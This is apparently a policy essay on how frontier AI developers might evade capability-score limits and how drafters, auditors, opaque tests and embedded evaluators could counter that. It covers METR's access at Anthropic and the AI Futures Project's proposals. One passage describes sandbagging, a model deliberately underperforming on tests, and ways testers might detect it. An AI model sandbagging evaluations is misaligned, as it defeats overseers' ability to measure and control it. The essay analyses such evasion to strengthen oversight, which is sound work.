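*Strategic classification* is a branch of computer science that studies how those subject to a known decision rule change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a jury publishes a rule and a contestant then spends money or effort to change the features the jury sees. The jury wants to make the same decisions it would have made if nobody had changed anything.

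If drafters know how much it costs a company to hide each point of a model's score, they can allow for the hiding when they set the limit. In an earlier example, a company lost $10 million in sales for each point it hid but avoided a delay costing $100 million, so it could gain by hiding up to 10 points. Drafters who want to stop models with true scores above 152 could therefore set the limit at 142. The company could pass a model with a true score of 152 by hiding 10 points. To pass a model with a true score of 155, it would have to hide 13 points and lose $130 million in sales, more than the delay would cost.

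This works only if the drafters know the costs and the costs are similar for everyone. A company that loses only $5 million for each hidden point could hide 20 and pass with a model worth 162. The rule also penalises honesty, because a company that hides nothing would have to stop at 142, ten points below what the drafters would have accepted. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, but showed that for arbitrary costs even an approximate answer can be computationally infeasible.

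They also assumed that every change is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allowed some changes to be real improvements. In one of their examples, a student can study, cheat in the exam or copy the homework. Cheating may be the easiest way to get a good exam mark, and copying the easiest way to get a good homework mark. But studying improves both, so it may take less effort than cheating and copying together.

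Their general result is that a rule can encourage an activity only if no mix of other activities produces equally good marks for less effort. If some rule that rewards higher marks can encourage an activity, a weighted sum of the marks can too. They assume that the evaluator knows how each activity affects each mark.

The same reasoning applies to scores that a developer wants to lower. Suppose an agreement limits a model's scores on a programming test and a research test. Real restraint lowers both scores by a point for $10 million, while a trick that lowers only one of them costs $6 million a point. If the agreement used only one test, the developer would use the trick. With both limits, the developer would need two tricks, which together cost $12 million, so restraint is cheaper. But if a single trick, such as testing the model carelessly on everything, lowers both scores by a point for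 $7 million, the developer would still choose the trick despite the second limit.

### Publishing the rule without the questions

The parties to a restraint commitment have to publish its rule, or they can't know what they have agreed to, but they don't have to publish the test questions. They could announce the subjects tested (programming and experimental design), the 60 percent limit and the name of the laboratory that will run the test, and leave the questions with the laboratory.

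Secret questions mainly prevent inflated scores, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. Under a restraint commitment, they help less. They keep the developer from running the test itself, so it can't try several versions of its model and submit the one that scores lowest, or learn its result early and delay the launch. But it can still submit a weaker model or one with weak settings.

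Who does the testing therefore matters more than who holds the questions. Outside testers would need to choose the harness, spend as much on elicitation as a developer that wanted a high score, and confirm that they have the company's best model. The AI Futures Project recommends including private benchmarks in a capability measure, and discusses *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. It says testers could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. It offers no experiment to show how often these methods work.

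Testing can also expose private questions. If the laboratory tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may then have a record of every question. Rotating the questions solves this but makes scores harder to compare. The usual remedy is to run some older models on both sets. If they average 60 percent on the old questions and 52 on the new ones, the drafters can lower the limit by 8 points. The accuracy of this correction depends on which older models are chosen, since a new set can favour some companies' models over others, as the revisions of the Intelligence Index did.

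### A limit on the highest of many scores

The two-test example could be extended to many tests, each with its own score ceiling, so that a model is in breach if it exceeds any one of them. If each of 20 tests required a different trick, a developer would have to develop all 20, while real restraint might lower all the scores at once.

The rule also catches specialised models. A model that scores 80, 60 and 70 on three tests meets a ceiling of 70 on the average score, but its 80 breaches a ceiling of 75 on each test. The rule also makes lobbying more predictable. A company close to the ceiling can never gain from adding a test or lose from dropping one, so everyone knows which proposals to examine for self-interest.

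Stopping when a model exceeds any one of several limits causes more false alarms than using a single limit. If a model that is safely within the limits has a 2 percent chance of exceeding each one by luck, it has a 33 percent chance of exceeding at least one of 20, assuming independent errors. Cutting that to 2 percent would require lowering the chance on each test to about 0.1 percent. If scores have a standard error of 2 points, this means raising every limit by about 2 points. Alternatively, a breach could lead to a second test with new questions instead of an immediate stop, which keeps the limits strict but gives the developer more time.

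### Keeping the developer guessing

Another way to discourage tricks is to hide which test will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would choose. They contrast this with American law schools, which knew the formula behind a magazine's rankings and cut their full-time places to raise their students' median test scores.

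In one model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for them. The employer wants balanced effort. If pay for each task rises with performance at a fixed, known rate, the employer can't get workers of both types, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. So the employer announces two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and picks one at random after the worker has acted. A cautious worker therefore puts some effort into both tasks.

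The uncertainty costs the employer money, because cautious workers want more pay for bearing risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better than any opaque one if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker isn't cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer gains too little from balance. They also prove that the opaque scheme does better in certain cases, including one where the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

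In a simplified example with fixed penalties, a coin toss will decide whether a developer faces a score limit in maths or in programming. Exceeding the limit that applies leads to a delay that costs the developer $100 million. Only the developer knows that holding back its model would cost it $20 million in maths and $60 million in programming.

| What the developer holds back | Cost if maths counts | Cost if programming counts | Average |
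|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Maths only | $20m | $120m | $70m |
| Programming only | $160m | $60m | $110m |
| Both | $80m | $80m | $80m |

A developer that cares only about the average cost holds back in maths alone and accepts the risk. A cautious one holds back in both areas, paying $80 million to avoid the risk of losing $120 million. If the costs were $35 million and $45 million instead, holding back in maths alone would cost $85 million on average, so even a developer indifferent to risk would hold back in both.

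Large AI companies regularly gamble billions on training runs, so most are probably not cautious about sums like these. Opacity should work better if the penalty is large enough to threaten the company. It doesn't protect against a trick that lowers both scores. It also makes promises harder to keep in good faith, since a company can't plan without knowing which limit applies. Anyone who knows the secret in advance can sell it or use it to help a favoured company. A public coin toss after the model is finished avoids that problem, because nobody knows the result beforehand.

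### Audits and fines

Random audits raise p in the escape condition. Auditors can examine a few releases thoroughly instead of all of them badly, and companies can't tell which releases to prepare for.

In the earlier example, a company that reports 152 for a model that can score 155 gains $70 million. If auditors examine half of all releases and detect 60 percent of the understated scores they examine, the chance of getting caught is 30 percent, and a fine above $233 million removes the gain. If they detect only 10 percent, the fine has to exceed $1.4 billion.

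Raising the fine to make up for weak auditing hurts honest companies. If auditors wrongly accuse 5 percent of the honest companies they examine, the smaller fine costs an honest company about $6 million per release on average, and the larger one costs $35 million. Volkswagen's customers and regulators could at least agree on how much nitrogen oxide came out of a car, but a benchmark score is easier to dispute. When an auditor gets 155 from a model and its developer got 152, the developer can say that the auditor is better at prompting.

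A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty except damage to its reputation, so an audit can expose a false score but can't make it unprofitable.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published its proposals for US regulation in August 2026, shortly after the employees' letter. None of its four options, in their preferred forms, relies on a capability score to decide whether a company has complied, although the second uses a score to adjust the rules. The project suggests introducing the options roughly in order, but with either the second or the third, not both.

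The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Compliance is fairly easy to check because any other use is a breach. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies might generate training data and save it for later, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It responds that frontier training would still be impossible and that the pause is only a stopgap.

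The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, so the effective share for capabilities is about 10 percent.

A company could evade the 70 percent rule by having a supposed customer generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The proposed remedy bans both and relies on auditors or whistleblowers to detect violations. A company could also label capability research as safety research, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. It would instead require companies to publish the code and results, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would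 pay for all of the research and give its competitors the benefit.

This meets the escape condition because companies could still cheat but would gain little from it. The effect would weaken if companies got too many exceptions for confidential code. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5 percent safety share, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the rules worked.

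Regulators would adjust the required shares of computing power using a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a company that expected stricter shares after a high score would want a low one. But a false score would no longer free the company from the limit altogether, because it would still have to give 95 percent of its computing power to customers and safety research until the regulator changed the rule.

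Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is less optimistic. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but finds them "fairly easy to game". Companies can also get around the limits without deception. Because the limits are percentages, a company that doubles its computing power also doubles the amount it can use for new capabilities.

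Under the third option, AI models could assist AI research only if they had finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. Developers would find it much harder to falsify that date than to understate a score. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the rule would keep the models doing research about 10 points behind the newest ones. If progress became twice as fast, the gap would double, so the rule would tighten automatically when it matters most. An alternative would cap the index score of models used for research, but the AI Futures Project considers that more complicated.

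A company could still claim that a model was only testing software or doing exempt safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such cases from records of what the model did, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. "Finished training" would also need a careful definition, because a developer might give a ten-month-old model a few weeks of extra training and call it an update, or build much better tools around it.

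The fourth option is a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month from each company's work. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. This option is attractive because a company could comply by becoming safer as well as by slowing down, for instance by using less efficient AI methods that people can understand better.

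Here the company would have to persuade the assessors, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure them. If the assessments are averaged, a single assessor who gives in can bring the result under the limit. For example, if three assessors with equal weight put the monthly risk at 0.3, 1.1 and 1.3 percent, the average is 0.9 and the company passes, although two of the three think it is over the limit. With the median, 1.1, the company would not pass. The AI Futures Project still calls this regime its best guess at the ideal, but says it needs more preparation and warns that a bad version could crowd out approaches that are harder to game.

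### Amodei's essays on pacing

Amodei's proposals also depend mainly on judgement. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that every frontier company have *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any commitment to pace development. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries.

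In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing the frontier. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

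The speed limit closely resembles the nine-month rule. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the index would rise about 2 to 3.5 points in that time. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. At the same rate, the index would rise about half a point in 14 days. Two weeks may be long enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but it would barely slow the company down.

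The last principle comes closest to a score ceiling. InfoCom describes it as a power to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. Neither report gives a number or a test for the limits. If legislators left regulators to choose the number and the test, companies would lobby over them, as they have over other thresholds.

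Mowshowitz supports most of these ideas but doubts that the reports and tests would have any force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, or even Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they wanted to. He notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping its own policy alongside it. He thinks such reports are useful as long as companies respect their spirit, but that readers can do no more than notice when companies don't. He adds that Anthropic's reports have often revealed embarrassing or alarming facts, so the companies that write such reports don't treat them purely as public relations.

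### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

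Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. If these evaluators checked a score limit, Anthropic could suppress a result that exceeded it. CNA cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are doing something good but not giving the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

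A separate METR investigation, begun before this programme, gives some idea of what access can achieve. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

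Anthropic's test for its automated research threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

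A figure just below a threshold would be expected either from a company that wanted to avoid crossing it or from one whose research really had sped up by a factor of slightly less than two, and the evidence doesn't settle which. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the figure was to the threshold. METR could, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

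In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the threshold for dramatic acceleration as already crossed.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could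 show other companies how to go faster. This argument is a serious one in the case of a restraint commitment, because publishing proof that one company has sped up might help its rivals do the same.

### What judgement costs

An evaluator can notice problems that a fixed number doesn't capture, such as careless testing, a hidden model or a well-timed objection to a benchmark. But relying on an evaluator also gives a company new ways to influence the result.

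The most familiar risk is *capture*, where overseers come to share the interests of the companies they oversee. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a strict evaluator may not be invited back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This removes one source of influence, but the company still chooses its evaluator. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode on pacing, describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust". If so, both sides know that replacing METR after a dispute would be difficult.

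Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it called for the race to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to have a government appoint the evaluators, as Amodei's call for legislation would allow, but then the government's motives matter too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei had plans for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it off.

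The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on computing power applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore a breach, but investigators could check the facts against a clear rule. By contrast, if an assessor puts one company's risk at 0.9 percent and another's at 1.1 percent, nobody can prove that the assessor was biased.

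Judgement is also inconsistent. Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same evidence on the speed of research and disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed, although both acted openly and neither was obviously wrong. Two companies with different evaluators could therefore receive different answers for equally capable models. A published metric would apply the same standard to both, even if that standard were a poor one.

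Fast AI development may weaken oversight based on judgement more than it weakens a numerical limit. Leicht warns that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even embedded evaluators may struggle to understand whether work is proceeding safely. An automatic limit on a model's age or on computing power doesn't require anyone to understand the latest research in time.

An agreement could use both a numerical limit and evaluators, and let either one stop a company. Suppose the limit misses 40 percent of dangerous models and the evaluators miss 30 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 12 percent get past both. A captured evaluator could then fail to stop a company but couldn't exempt it from the limit. Combining them again produces more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 10 percent of safe models, together they stop 19 percent. The benefit shrinks if the same tactic, such as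 hiding a model, gets past both.

### When a crude metric is better than none

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. Someone who agrees could still support a published limit, because a limit that companies partly evade may restrain them more than no limit. Under a ceiling of 152, a developer that can understate its score by up to 5 points could build a model with a true score of 157. Without the ceiling, it might have built one that scores 170. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the ceiling still delays the developer by about 11 months.

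The defence holds only if the gap between score and capability is bounded. Outside testers with good access can keep that gap small, even if they can't close it. If a company can withhold a model from them entirely, the ceiling of 152 may fail to limit capability while giving the company a new reason for secrecy. The public then knows less about AI progress than it would without the promise.

A leaky limit can also do harm if it pushes companies towards abilities more dangerous than those it measures, as the multitask model allows, or if it replaces better oversight. A government might accept a published score instead of placing inspectors inside the companies, who could find a hidden model that the score wouldn't reveal. The AI Futures Project worries about the same problem in reverse, that bad risk assessments could crowd out stricter rules.

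People who use the score also need to know how far it can be wrong. If a model scores 151.9 under a limit of 152, an overseer can still make good use of the figure by planning for a model whose true capability could be as high as 157. An overseer who takes 151.9 as exact may approve safeguards that are too weak for the model the company has built.
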